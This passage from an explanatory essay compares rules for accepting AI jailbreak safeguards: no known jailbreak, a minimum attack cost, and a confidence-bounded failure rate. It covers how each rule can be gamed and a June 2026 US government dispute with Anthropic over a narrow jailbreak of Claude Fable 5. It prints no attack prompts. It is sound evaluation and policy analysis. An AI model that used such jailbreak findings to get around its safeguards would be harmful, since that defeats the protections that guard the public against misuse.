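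A developer can also allow for attackers who divide their spending well. The original 1,000 attackers spend $14,000 in total. On the fitted curve, the best way to divide that money in advance is to spend about $12.50 on each of 1,120 requests, which would produce about 146 successes. The developer can use this as an upper limit without predicting how attackers will behave. The limit depends on a cap on their total spending and on the curve remaining accurate, and a new method of attack could make both the cap and the curve irrelevant.

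### Rules for accepting a safeguard

Whoever decides whether a safeguard is good enough could consider whether anyone knows of a jailbreak, how much it costs to break the safeguard, or how likely it is to fail at a given level of attacker effort. The invented safeguard shows how much the choice among these criteria matters.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| No known jailbreak | Fails, because 39 of the 200 attacks succeeded |
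| Median cost of at least $50 | Passes, with an estimated median of $77 |
| 95% confidence that at most 5% of $5 attacks succeed | Fails, with an estimate of 4.5% but an upper bound of 9.1% |

A rule of "no known jailbreak" needs no statistics, and it makes sense when a single success would be catastrophic and attackers could easily repeat it. However, it penalises careful testing, because a developer could improve its chances of approval by running fewer tests. A safeguard that fails on 0.1% of independent tests has a 90% chance of passing all of 100 tests, but less than a 1% chance of passing all of 5,000.

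A rule that requires a minimum attack cost accounts for the attacker's effort, and the minimum is easy to compare with likely attackers' budgets. The result depends on which cost the rule uses. The invented safeguard would pass a $50 minimum based on median capacity, even though 40% of $50 attacks on it succeed. A rule based on the average cost, such as FAR.AI's $14,200 floor, has a similar weakness. The rule works better if it uses the HCLPF, the budget at which the tester has 95% confidence that at most 5% of attacks succeed. For the invented safeguard, the HCLPF is only about $3.10, even if the small number of tests is the only source of error.

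Requiring an HCLPF of at least $5 is the same as setting a maximum failure probability of 5% at $5 with 95% confidence. This rule rewards testing, because more tests narrow the interval and make a safe system more likely to pass. It is also the most open to manipulation. A developer can choose weak testers, easy requests or a lenient judge, or leave untried attacks out of the uncertainty estimate. A regulator would have to fix these conditions in advance and have an independent party check them.

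The rules can also work together. Touzet and colleagues reviewed nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with probability estimates for other risks. An AI regulator could, for instance, forbid release while anyone knows of a jailbreak that gives novices substantial help with biological weapons, and set a maximum failure probability for less serious misuse. The ban would still be weaker than an engineering guarantee, because a developer can't prove that no such jailbreak exists. For this reason, Touzet and colleagues want more research on AI systems whose safety developers can prove.

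### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government and Anthropic publicly disagreed about how much jailbreak resistance is acceptable. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with additional safeguards. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered the company to get permission before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, as Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company disabled both models for all customers.

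The government said a trusted partner had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced* (Gold, 2026) identifies the partner as Amazon, based on CNN's reporting. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes the finding as a narrow jailbreak that revealed a few minor, previously known software flaws. According to the company, other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak.

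Anthropic's position is close to a minimum-cost rule. The company wanted any jailbreak to be either narrow or very expensive to find, and relied on monitoring to detect attacks that succeeded. It argued that withdrawing a model over one narrow jailbreak would, if applied to every company, stop nearly all new releases. That is a fair criticism of a "no known jailbreak" rule, because skilled testers have found jailbreaks in every leading system. It is less clear whether the government was applying such a rule. Anthropic says the order gave no details of the security concern, and CNAS reports that the order came after the company did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. The government may have objected to Anthropic's response as much as to the jailbreak.

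The claim about other public models concerns how much harm a failure would cause, not how likely it is. In the model by Clymer and colleagues, a jailbreak adds little harm if attackers can get the same help elsewhere, even if it works every time. This argument would be strong if the jailbreak could reveal only simple flaws, but one demonstration shows only what someone obtained on that occasion. A more persistent attacker might use the same method to get help that only Fable 5 could give.

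Neither side published a failure probability, and we can't estimate one from a single successful method without knowing how many attempts were made, how much effort they took and the range of requests on which the method worked. CNAS recommends that US agencies set up a permanent process to reproduce reported jailbreaks, try variations and run them against other companies' models. This would provide much of the missing evidence and test Anthropic's claim that other models give the same help. The agencies could then match their response to the danger, from repairing a single weakness to cutting off public access.

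The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on June 30. Ghaffary and Eastland report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote, in a letter seen by Bloomberg, that Anthropic had promised to deter and address security risks and to work with the government on standards for future models. Neither side explained what Anthropic had changed in Fable 5, according to Gold, so other developers can't tell from the episode what level of protection the government would accept.
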